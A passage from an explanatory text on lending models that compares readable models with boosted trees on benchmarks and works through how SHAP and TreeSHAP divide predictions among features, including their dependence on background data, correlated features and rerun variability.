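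Together, these claims justify requiring developers of lending models to try a readable model first and show what the firm would lose by using it, but they don't justify a ban on boosted trees in lending. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, most people never try a readable model.

### The measured gap

In Caruana and colleagues' hospital studies, the readable model was about as accurate as boosted trees. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.857, against 0.849 for a form of boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. On the much larger readmission dataset, the readable model and the boosted trees both scored 0.783, well above logistic regression's 0.752. The curves helped partly because they followed the data more closely than bands chosen by people. When the researchers gave their model the age ranges and other bands that medical experts had drawn up for the original project, its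 AUC for pneumonia fell by about 0.01.

Benchmarks with more datasets are less favourable to the explainable boosting machine (EBM). When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in 2025, the EBM's Elo rating at default settings was 1202, close to XGBoost's 1229, but tuning helped boosted trees much more than it helped the EBM.

| Tuned model, 2025 | Elo | Error if the best model's is 100 |
|---|---|---|
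| CatBoost | 1475 | 108 |
| XGBoost | 1409 | 110 |
| EBM | 1236 | 118 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 882 | 146 |

CatBoost would beat the EBM in about 80 per cent of head-to-head comparisons, but the EBM's typical error was only about 7 per cent larger than XGBoost's. The linear models' typical error was about a third larger than XGBoost's. The error figures are approximate conversions from average improvability, with the best model of 2025 as the reference.

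Foundation models have since widened the gap between the EBM and the top of the leaderboard. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) published the rankings at the end of October, and no version of the EBM was among the top 38 of the 99 entries. Any entry ranked below 38th would be expected to lose about 97 per cent of its matches against the leader, Kumo Tabular.

These averages conceal large differences between datasets. The next table shows the AUC of tuned models on eight of TabArena's business datasets.

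| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.795 |
| Bank customer churn | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.870 |
| Airline satisfaction | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
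| In-vehicle coupons | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| Amazon employee access | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.859 | 0.883 |

On the first three lending datasets, a bank would lose almost no accuracy by choosing the EBM. German credit has only 1,000 rows, and its gap of about 0.01 is smaller than the variation between test splits. The EBM's error (1 minus the AUC) is 22 per cent larger than XGBoost's on the coupon data and more than twice as large on airline satisfaction. On the Amazon data, even logistic regression beat the EBM. The coupon and Amazon tables consist mostly or entirely of categories, and their outcomes may depend on combinations of features that a few pairs can't capture.

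*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (September 2026) found no gap between the EBM and XGBoost, which both scored 0.843. CatBoost and the foundation model TabICL scored 0.844. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a GPU, so firms that rule out foundation models for being slow need not rule out an EBM for that reason.

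There is less evidence about how readable models perform on later periods and unfamiliar customers. TabArena uses only random splits, and the BeyondArena results that Cheng and colleagues published include linear models but no EBM or other readable model. Going by the ratings on the 98 classification datasets, a tuned linear model would beat tuned LightGBM in about a quarter of their matches, so even a very simple model is sometimes the better choice.

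### When the gap is worth paying for

A lender can convert the gap into money by setting both models to refuse the same number of applicants. Every extra mistake by the weaker model then swaps a good borrower for one who defaults. If there are $d$ extra swaps per application and $N$ applications, the extra cost is

$$N\,d\,(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$$

Suppose a good loan earns £500, a default costs £2,000, and the readable model makes one extra swap per 1,000 applications. A lender with 5,000 applications a year loses £12,500 a year, which could easily be less than the cost of validating a more complicated model. A lender with two million applications a year loses £5 million and has good reason to use boosted trees or a foundation model. Each lender has to measure $d$ at its own threshold and on later applicants, because a difference in AUC doesn't determine it.

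The formula leaves out mistakes that raise accuracy on the test data. If past loans contain a pattern like the one for asthma, the more accurate model may have learned it better, and its advantage will shrink or disappear once the lender changes how it treats those customers. Reading the curves before release can prevent this even when the score alone decides each case, so a lender can have good reason to keep a readable model in a fully automated system. A wrong curve would do little harm in choosing who gets a coupon, so there the firm may as well use the model that predicts best.

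## How a prediction is divided among its features

Software can split each of a boosted-tree model's predictions exactly into contributions from individual features, which is the third premise in the case for these models. However, the split depends on what the software assumes about features it treats as unknown. For one invented loan applicant, the debt-to-income ratio accounts for 61, 72 or 83 per cent of the difference between the applicant's score and the average under three common assumptions, even though the contributions add up exactly to that difference each time.

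### Importance across a whole table

Older measures give each feature one number for the whole model, called its global importance. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes three. Gain adds up the reduction in loss from every split on a feature, and split count is the number of those splits. Permutation importance measures how much the model's error rises when one column of the test data is shuffled, so that, for example, each borrower gets somebody else's income.

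In the three-tree model of the eight loans, the debt-to-income ratio accounts for 90 per cent of the importance by gain but only two thirds by split count.

Such numbers help developers find columns that the model barely uses, but they can't explain one case. They are the same for every applicant, so a refused applicant would get the same list of reasons as an accepted one. The ratio raised some borrowers' scores and lowered others', and its 90 per cent doesn't distinguish between them. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), global measures did significantly worse than individual explanations on many of the benchmark tests.

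Gain and split count can also mislead as global measures. The 2018 paper compares two small trees that score a patient's risk of disease. The first gives 80 points to patients with both a fever and a cough, and none to anyone else. The second is the same but adds 10 points for a cough, so cough matters more in the second tree. However, the first tree tests fever first and the second tests cough first, and in these trees the later test gets more of the gain. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common and squared error is the loss, cough's share of the gain falls from 67 per cent in the first tree to 44 per cent in the second. Permutation importance doesn't have this problem.

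### From one path to every order

A simple tree can illustrate how to explain one prediction. Its outputs, in log-odds, are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The eight loans are the background data, the reference cases that software uses to fill in unknown features.

| Debt-to-income ratio | Time in job | Tree's output | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Either | −0.5 | E, F, G, H |
| High | Short | 1.5 | A, B, C |
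| High | Long | 0.5 | D |

The average output for the eight loans is (4 × (−0.5) + 3 × 1.5 + 0.5)/8 = 0.375. The output for an applicant with a high ratio and a short time in the job is 1.5, which is 1.125 above the average. An explanation has to divide that 1.125 between the two features.

One method follows the applicant down the tree and credits each feature with the change in average output after its test. The four high-ratio loans have an average output of 1.25, so the ratio gets 1.25 − 0.375 = 0.875, and time in the job gets the remaining 0.25. These credits depend on which test comes first. A tree that tested time in the job first could give every applicant the same score as this tree does, but the four short-job loans average 1.0, so time in the job would get 0.625 and the ratio only 0.5.

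Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in game theory in 1953. Shapley wanted to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together, and averaged each player's marginal contribution over all the orders in which they could join. Here the players are the features. The payoff $v(S)$, also known as the value function, is the model's expected output when it knows only the features in the set $S$. With $M$ features in a full set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

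$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ becomes known. The fraction in front of it is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022, *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*). With two features, each comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half. With three, the empty set and the pair of other features each have a weight of 1/3, and each of the other features alone has a weight of 1/6.

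Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the score and the average.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the payoff, whatever else is known, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that always change the payoff by the same amount get the same credit.
- Linearity: if a payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits for those two.

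For boosted trees, linearity is the most useful property, because it allows software to explain each tree separately and add up the results.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) for Shapley values used this way. They showed that six existing methods explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. They proved that Shapley values are the only explanations of this form that always add up to the prediction, assign zero to missing features, and are consistent. Consistency means that a feature's credit can't fall when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. For a patient with both symptoms, moving from the first disease tree to the second raises cough's credit from 30 points to 35 and leaves fever's at 30.

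The equal split for the first tree also seems natural to people. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 participants to divide the 60 points between fever and cough, the most common answer was 30 each. The participants could see the whole model, though, because it was a single tree, which would be impossible with hundreds of trees.

### What it means for a feature to be unknown

The uniqueness proofs assume that somebody has already chosen $v$. Leaving a cell blank isn't a good way to find the model's output without that feature. XGBoost would treat the blank as a fact about the borrower, as it did with the ninth borrower, who had no recorded ratio. Software instead averages the model's output over possible values of the unknown features:

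$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\text{unknown}})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ denotes the applicant's known values. The formula doesn't specify how to draw the unknown ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with a conditional expectation, which averages over cases that share the applicant's known values. To simplify the calculation, they allowed the features to be treated as independent. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley value, including ones that replace unknown features with zeros or averages. This section works through the two versions that TreeSHAP offers and Lundberg and Lee's original definition.

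### One applicant, three answers

When the software fills in features independently and only the ratio is known, it keeps the applicant's high ratio and takes a time in the job from each of the eight loans. Four of those times are short, which gives 1.5, and four are long, which gives 0.5, so the average is 1.0. If only time in the job is known, the software keeps the applicant's value for that and takes the ratios from the eight loans. Four are high, which gives 1.5, and four are low, which gives −0.5, so the average is 0.5.

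If the ratio comes first, it adds 1.0 − 0.375 = 0.625 and time in the job adds 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. If time in the job comes first, it adds 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125 and the ratio adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders:

$$\phi_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{0.625+1.0}{2}=0.8125,\qquad \phi_{\text{job}}=\frac{0.5+0.125}{2}=0.3125$$

**Using the tree's branch counts.** When the tree tests an unknown feature, this method follows both branches and weights them by the number of training loans that went each way. With only the ratio known, it goes to the high-ratio branch, where three of the four loans have a short time in the job. The result is ¾ × 1.5 + ¼ × 0.5 = 1.25. With only time in the job known, half the weight goes to the low-ratio leaf and half to the leaf for a high ratio and a short time in the job, so the result is ½ × (−0.5) + ½ × 1.5 = 0.5. The contributions are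 then

$$\phi_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{(1.25-0.375)+(1.5-0.5)}{2}=0.9375,\qquad \phi_{\text{job}}=\frac{(1.5-1.25)+(0.5-0.375)}{2}=0.1875$$

**Conditioning on the data.** This method averages only over loans that match the applicant's known features. The four high-ratio loans, A to D, again average 1.25. The four loans with a short time in the job are A, B, C and E, which average (3 × 1.5 − 0.5)/4 = 1.0. This gives

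$$\phi_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{(1.25-0.375)+(1.5-1.0)}{2}=0.6875,\qquad \phi_{\text{job}}=\frac{(1.5-1.25)+(1.0-0.375)}{2}=0.4375$$

| | Independent | Branch counts | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature known | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Output with only the ratio known | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Output with only time in job known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Output with both known | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
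| Contribution of the ratio | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 0.6875 |
| Contribution of time in job | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.4375 |

The answers differ because the features are correlated. Three of the four borrowers with a short time in the job have a high ratio, compared with one of the four with a long time. Conditioning therefore attributes to a short time in the job some of the effect of the high ratio that usually comes with it. If the data contained two loans with each combination of features, all three methods would agree.

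Branch counts capture the correlation in only one direction, because this tree tests the ratio first. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge that using branch counts can produce different explanations for equivalent trees. If the example tree tested time in the job before the ratio, every applicant would get the same score, but branch counts would give each feature 0.5625. The other two methods' answers would not change, since they use only the model's outputs.

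A single number per feature also hides interactions. With independent filling, knowing only the ratio raises the output by 0.625, and knowing only time in the job raises it by 0.125. These add up to 0.75, and the remaining 0.375 appears only when both are known. Shapley values split that 0.375 equally between the two features. Lundberg and colleagues also developed SHAP interaction values, which show the interaction separately, but their method multiplies the running time by the number of features.

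### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every subset

The two-feature example has four subsets to evaluate. A model with 30 features has about a billion, and with 100 features a direct calculation is impossible in practice. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the structure of the trees to get the same result without evaluating every subset.

Shapley values are linear, so an algorithm can compute them for each leaf separately and add the results. A leaf depends only on the features that the tree tests on the way to it, so all other features get zero credit for that leaf and can be ignored. Under XGBoost's default depth limit, at most six features remain, with at most 64 subsets to consider.

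In the branch-count mode, each leaf contributes its number, multiplied by one factor for each feature on its path, to the average output. If a feature is known, its factor is 1 if the applicant passes the tests on it and 0 otherwise. If the feature is unknown, its factor is the share of training loans that passed. For the high-ratio, short-job leaf, with neither feature known, the result is 1.5 × ½ × ¾ = 0.5625. The same calculation for all three leaves gives this table.

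| Leaf | Neither known | Ratio known | Job known | Both known | Credit to ratio | Credit to job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ratio | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| High ratio, short job | 0.5625 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.65625 | 0.28125 |
| High ratio, long job | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.03125 | −0.09375 |
| Total | 0.375 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9375 | 0.1875 |

The low-ratio leaf gives the ratio positive credit because knowing that the applicant has a high ratio rules out that leaf's negative output.

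TreeSHAP avoids listing the subsets of features on a path by keeping one running total for each subset size and updating the totals at each test. This works because the weight in Shapley's formula depends on how many features are known, not on which ones. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, but those subsets come in only 11 sizes. At the leaf, the algorithm removes one feature at a time from the totals to find that feature's credit. With up to $D$ features on the path and up to $D$ steps for each, this takes time proportional to $D^2$.

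For a model with $M$ features and $T$ trees, each with up to $L$ leaves and a depth of up to $D$, explaining one prediction takes time proportional to $TLD^2$, compared with $TL2^M$ for a direct calculation. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction in 0.08 seconds for an XGBoost model with 100 features and 1,000 trees, each ten tests deep.

### Comparing the applicant with one loan at a time

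TreeSHAP's other mode fills in features independently. It compares the applicant with one background loan at a time and averages the results. Laberge and Pequignot proved that this also avoids searching through subsets.

To reach a given leaf, a mixture of the applicant's and the background loan's features must pass every test on the path. If only the applicant passes a test, that feature must come from the applicant, and if only the background loan passes, it must come from the loan. If neither passes, or if one feature would have to come from both, no mixture can reach the leaf. Otherwise exactly one choice of the relevant features works. Suppose the leaf's number is $w$, and reaching it requires $a$ features from the applicant and $b$ from the background loan. The credits are then

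$$+\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,w\quad\text{and}\quad-\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,w$$

for each feature from the applicant and each feature from the loan, respectively.

Loan G has a low ratio and a long time in the job. The high-ratio, short-job leaf needs both features from the applicant, so each gets half of 1.5, or 0.75. The high-ratio, long-job leaf needs the applicant's ratio and G's time in the job, so the ratio gets 0.25 and time in the job gets −0.25. The low-ratio leaf needs only G's ratio, which gives the ratio another 0.5. In total, the ratio gets 1.5 and time in the job gets 0.5, which add up to the difference of 2 between the applicant's output and G's.

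| Background loan | Difference from applicant | Credit to ratio | Credit to job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| F, G and H (each) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of all eight | 1.125 | 0.8125 | 0.3125 |

The choice of background data can therefore change the explanation completely. The applicant's high score is attributed to time in the job if the only comparison is with D, and to the ratio if the only comparison is with E.

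The running time is proportional to $TRL$, where $R$ is the number of background cases. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background cases in their experiments.

Users may not realise which mode they have chosen. The SHAP package, the usual software for these calculations, defaults to "auto" and, according to Laberge and Pequignot, uses independent filling whenever the user supplies a reference dataset. XGBoost's built-in function uses branch counts. Two analysts explaining the same score could therefore report contributions of 0.8125 and 0.9375 for the same ratio without either making a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the modes give different results whenever features are correlated, as income, age and debt usually are.

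Neither mode conditions on the data as Lundberg and Lee's original definition requires. Matching rows are easy to find among eight loans with two features, but a lender using thirty features may have no past loan that matches an applicant on even ten of them. It would then need a separate model to estimate the missing averages.

### Later speed-ups

TreeSHAP can still be slow for a firm with millions of predictions to explain. In *GPUTreeShap*, Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020) ran it on a graphics processor and calculated SHAP values up to 19 times faster than on two 20-core CPUs, and interaction values up to 340 times faster.

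Other researchers reduced the amount of calculation. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) does some of the calculation in advance for every subset of features on each path. This makes the time per prediction proportional to $D$ instead of $D^2$, but the memory required doubles with each added level of depth. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) achieves the same speedup without the extra memory, although Wettenstein and colleagues warn that it is numerically unstable.

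Their own method replaces the average over orders with an average over probabilities. Suppose the ratio is known with probability $q$. In the branch-count version of the example, learning the time in the job then adds $0.125(1-q)+0.25q$ on average. Averaging over all values of $q$ from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^1\bigl[0.125(1-q)+0.25q\bigr]dq=0.1875$$

which is the same answer as before. For a whole model, the expression inside the integral is a polynomial. Evaluating it at eight fixed values of $q$ gives the exact integral if no path tests more than 16 different features. For longer paths, the error in the experiments was too small to matter at the precision of the output. On 12 benchmark models, this was between 1.06 and 10.59 times faster than the original TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. XGBoost adopted the method in June 2026, according to the release notes *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*.

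Independent filling has also become much faster. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) describes a method that doesn't have to compare every applicant with every background case. The method explained predictions for 3 million rows using 5 million background cases, which would otherwise require 15 trillion comparisons. It took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 on a GPU, while the best earlier method took 44 minutes. At these speeds, firms no longer have to use branch counts to save time.

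### Why contributions add up in log-odds

A boosted model adds its trees' outputs in log-odds, and because Shapley values are linear, TreeSHAP can add each feature's contributions across trees on the same scale. Probabilities don't add up this way, because how much one tree changes the probability depends on what the other trees have already added.

With independent filling, the applicant's log-odds go from 0.375 to 1.5, which raises the probability from 0.593 to 0.818. Time in the job contributes 0.3125 to the log-odds. Adding this contribution after the ratio's raises the probability from 0.766 to 0.818, or 5 percentage points, while adding it first raises the probability from 0.593 to 0.665, or 7 points. If an analyst converts each contribution into percentage points separately, the results may not add up to the total change in probability.

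Each contribution does multiply the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by a fixed factor. Adding 0.3125 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{0.3125}$, or 1.37, whatever the log-odds were before. A lender could say that, compared with past borrowers, time in the job raised this applicant's odds of default by 37 per cent, though many readers would find percentage points easier to understand.

Software can use the same procedure to calculate Shapley values for probabilities instead of log-odds. The average probability across the eight loans is 0.573, so the difference to explain is 0.244. With independent filling, 0.183 of that goes to the ratio and 0.061 to time in the job. This is easy to calculate directly with two features, but the tree-by-tree shortcut doesn't work for a large ensemble, because the trees' outputs are added together before a curve converts the total from log-odds to a probability.

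In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues proposed an approximation that scales the log-odds contributions for each background case to add up to the difference in probability, then averages over the cases. In the example, this gives 0.179 for the ratio and 0.066 for time in the job. The total is exact, although the way it is divided among the features is slightly off. An explanation in percentage points can therefore add up exactly without giving exact Shapley values.

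### Models without trees

Some models are even easier to explain than boosted trees. If features are independent, a feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. In an explainable boosting machine without terms for pairs of features, the height of a feature's curve at the applicant's value is its Shapley value when the training rows are the background data.

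For most other models, software has to estimate Shapley values by sampling. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, draws a sample of feature subsets and estimates $v(S)$ for each. It then fits a linear model with one coefficient per feature, giving each subset the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With ten features, a subset with one known feature has 70 times the weight of a subset with five. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the subsets with these weights gives the exact Shapley values. If only a sample of subsets is used, the estimates vary from run to run.

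TreeSHAP has no sampling error, but reducing that variation in sampled estimates takes a lot of computing. For a dataset of 10,745 hospital visits with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would need almost two days on one processor to produce reasonably stable estimates, and more than three years for interaction values.

Sampling is particularly slow with tabular foundation models, so *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) trains a small one, ShapPFN, to produce its own attributions. ShapPFN outputs a base value and one contribution per feature, which add up to its prediction in log-odds. During pretraining, the program replaces some features with values from other rows and averages the resulting predictions. It penalises the network if this average differs from the base value plus the contributions of the features left unchanged.

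Sena and Azevedo compared ShapPFN's contributions with KernelSHAP's on 14 datasets. KernelSHAP took 610 seconds on average to explain 50 cases, while ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds. ShapPFN's contributions accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in KernelSHAP's. Without the penalty, that figure fell to 18 per cent, even though the contributions still added up to the prediction. Contributions that add up to the prediction are therefore not necessarily Shapley values.

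ShapPFN had an average AUC of 0.848 on a wider set of datasets, the same as a similar small model without attributions. An older version of TabPFN scored 0.872, so ShapPFN's gap from a perfect AUC of 1 was 19 per cent larger. Sena and Azevedo pretrained ShapPFN only on tables with two to five features. They tested its explanations only on datasets with few features, because KernelSHAP was too slow on the rest. A lender whose data has thirty features can't yet assume that the attributions would be as accurate, or that the method would work as well in a leading foundation model.

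A firm can also keep its existing model and train a separate network to predict the attributions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did this for logistic regression and LightGBM, using each of their eight versions of the Shapley value. The network can explain a case in a single pass, which is fast enough for payment systems that allow only milliseconds. Its results were closest to KernelSHAP's when zeros replaced the unknown features. Even then, the network's top feature differed from KernelSHAP's in about one case in ten.

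## What an attribution does and does not establish

The fourth premise in the case for boosted trees, that a prediction's contributions tell a person why the model gave that score, is true only in a narrow sense. The contributions show how much each feature raised or lowered the score relative to the average for a chosen set of background cases. They don't show what would happen if a feature changed, whether an equally accurate model would produce the same contributions, or whether the score is right.

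### The model, the data and the world

An attribution is faithful to the model if it correctly describes how the model's output depends on its inputs. It is true to the data if it shows which features carry information about the outcome among people like those in the table. A causal effect, by contrast, is how much the outcome itself would change if somebody changed the feature.

Two correlated features can separate the three. Suppose the lender adds a column to the eight loans showing whether the borrower has recently taken a payday loan. All four borrowers with a high debt-to-income ratio have taken one, and none of the others has. The two columns divide the loans identically, so splitting on either gives the same gain and the software has to break the tie. If it picks the payday column, the first tree gives log-odds of +0.5 to people with a payday loan and −0.5 to everyone else, and never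 tests the ratio.

For an applicant with a high ratio and a payday loan, software that fills in unknown features independently gives the payday loan the whole 0.5 and the ratio zero. This attribution is faithful to the model, because changing the ratio would not change the score, but it is not faithful to the data, in which the ratio predicts default exactly as well as the payday loan does. It may also be wrong about causes. If heavy debts led these borrowers both to take payday loans and to default, an applicant who avoided payday loans but kept the debts would get a better score and be just as likely to default.

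Even faithfulness is hard to measure. A common test removes features in order of their contributions and checks how quickly the model becomes uncertain. But the tester has to choose what to put in place of each removed feature, and that same choice is why the attributions disagreed. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran this and other tests on their eight versions of the Shapley value, no version did best on all of them.

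### Credit for features the model never uses

If the software conditions on the data instead, the payday loan and the ratio get 0.25 each, so half the credit goes to a column that the tree never tests. This happens because everyone with a high ratio has a payday loan, so knowing either fact is enough to predict an output of +0.5.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues against conditioning and favours filling in missing features independently of the known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the problem from American health survey data. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received credit under conditioning because it is correlated with features that were.

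The problem with independent filling is that it scores people who don't exist. In the example, it combines a high ratio with no payday loan, which none of the eight borrowers has. In a larger table, it might give a 19-year-old thirty years in the same job. Nobody has checked the model's scores for such cases against outcomes, yet those scores affect the contributions calculated for real applicants. Conditioning mostly avoids this, and the credit it gives to unused features can even be useful. If a lender deletes the ethnicity column but the model partly reconstructs ethnicity from postcodes, conditional values can reveal the connection.

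Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that Shapley values have a basic flaw as explanations because there are two incompatible versions of them. Chen and colleagues replied that each version suits a different purpose and supported this with two experiments.

In the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The predicted risk fell much faster when the Shapley values were computed with independent filling. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model, a feature's Shapley value with independent filling is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average. The experiment confirms what the values mean, but it doesn't show that boosted trees,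 which can include interactions between features, would behave the same way.

The other experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditioning found more of the 40 because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model had kept only one of them. Sharing credit this way would help a biologist looking for genes to study, but not a refused applicant who wants to know what the lender's model did.

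This reply is good but limited, because it makes every attribution depend on a choice that the reader may not know about. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes that choice as controversial.

A feature can receive conditional credit even when it has no effect of its own on the outcome, because it is associated with other features. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated loan applicants using their own formula for who defaulted, so they could change the formula and recompute the true values. When they removed instalment debt from it, the feature's average credit among declined applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116. Nearly all of the original credit had come from the association between instalment debt and other signs of financial stress.

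Neither version measures causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) proposes a third, which measures how the model's output would change if somebody intervened on a feature in the world. The result depends on why the features are correlated. If heavy debts lead people to take payday loans, the ratio in the example gets half the credit, because raising somebody's debts would also lead them to take a payday loan. If losing a job causes both the debts and the loans, the ratio gets none. The eight rows are the same in either case, so someone has to use knowledge from outside the table to decide which explanation is right. Even then, the result describes the causes of the model's score, which may not be the causes of default.

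### The choice of comparison

After a firm decides how to fill in unknown features, it still has to choose the background cases. Sudjianto and Burakov compared each declined applicant in their simulation with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. They chose the 50 either at random or by picking those who shared the most leaves with the declined applicant in the boosted model. Switching between these methods changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of declined applicants.

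The table shows the case they selected to illustrate a large change. The contributions are in log-odds, and positive numbers count against the applicant.

| Group of features | Compared with a random 50 | Compared with the most similar 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Credit cards and other revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | −0.44 | +0.01 |

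The applicant had one seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit. The random group was also using 53 per cent on average, but only about half of its members had ever been late with a payment, so late payments explain the gap. Everyone in the similar group had been late, but they were using only 27 per cent of their credit, so card use explains most of the gap. Both columns add up to the same gap, about 1.75, and both are faithful to the model. A lender could truthfully give either reason, so it should settle on the comparison group before it sees who has been refused.

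### Encoding, methods and repeated runs

Attributions also depend on how a developer divides information into columns. Suppose a model adds 1.2 to the log-odds only when an applicant has both a high debt-to-income ratio and late payments, and the background case has neither. Each feature then gets 0.6. If the developer replaces the ratio with separate columns for debts and income, the increase requires high debts, low income and late payments together, and each gets 0.4. Late payments' share of the attribution falls from half to a third, although the applicant's score hasn't changed.

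Hwang and colleagues showed in 2025 that ordinary data preparation, such as grouping ages into bands, can change SHAP values and could help a firm obscure discrimination. One remedy is to treat related columns as a single feature and replace them together, as Sudjianto and Burakov did. They note that adding up the separate TreeSHAP values afterwards doesn't generally give the same answer. Grouping columns also loses detail, since a large contribution from "revolving credit" doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

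Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. A method that measures how tiny changes in an applicant's income affect the prediction can give a different result from one that compares the applicant's income with other people's.

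Sampling-based SHAP can give different reasons for the same decision when it is rerun, which is harder to excuse than disagreement between methods. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the model and the applicant fixed and reran SHAP with a new set of 100 background cases each time. For one refusal in the German Credit data, the top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan in the first run, but savings, the state of the current account and credit history in the second. On the larger Give Me Some Credit dataset, two runs gave different leading features in 42.9 per cent of comparisons.

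Both results come from a transformer neural network and don't directly apply to boosted trees, for which TreeSHAP calculates exact values. But those values are exact only for the background cases TreeSHAP receives. If a firm draws a new background sample for each report, the attributions could vary again.

Summarising the background data with a few typical cases makes the runs agree much better, but Hwang and colleagues found that the results could be far from those based on all the training data. For Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed substantially in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons. A firm can therefore get similar contributions on every run that still differ from the ones it meant to calculate.

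### Models built to hide a feature

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer could use the unrealistic cases that SHAP software creates to hide a model's reliance on a forbidden feature, such as race. The developer adds a detector that predicts whether a row describes a real person. The model then scores real applicants using the forbidden feature and rows that look artificial using a harmless one. Because SHAP mostly tests the model on artificial rows, it attributes the scores to the harmless feature.

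A firm is very unlikely to build such a model by accident, so the attack matters mainly to auditors and regulators. An auditor who has the trees can check whether any of them tests the forbidden feature. One who can only request scores can compare real applicants who differ mainly in that feature, since the detector classifies them as genuine. An auditor who receives only the firm's SHAP charts cannot detect the attack. The firm could also mislead this auditor without altering its model, by choosing background cases that make the forbidden feature look unimportant.

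### What a contribution implies about changing a feature

A contribution of +0.5 from the debt-to-income ratio does not, in general, guarantee that a lower ratio would have reduced the risk score, though many readers will assume it does. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for SHAP and every other method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up, and linear if, when a model is just a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature gets the credit its own curve would get alone.

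Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near an applicant, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls". The user applies some rule to the attribution. Let specificity be the rule's chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity its chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst model that fits the description. Then

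$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule can guarantee anything better.

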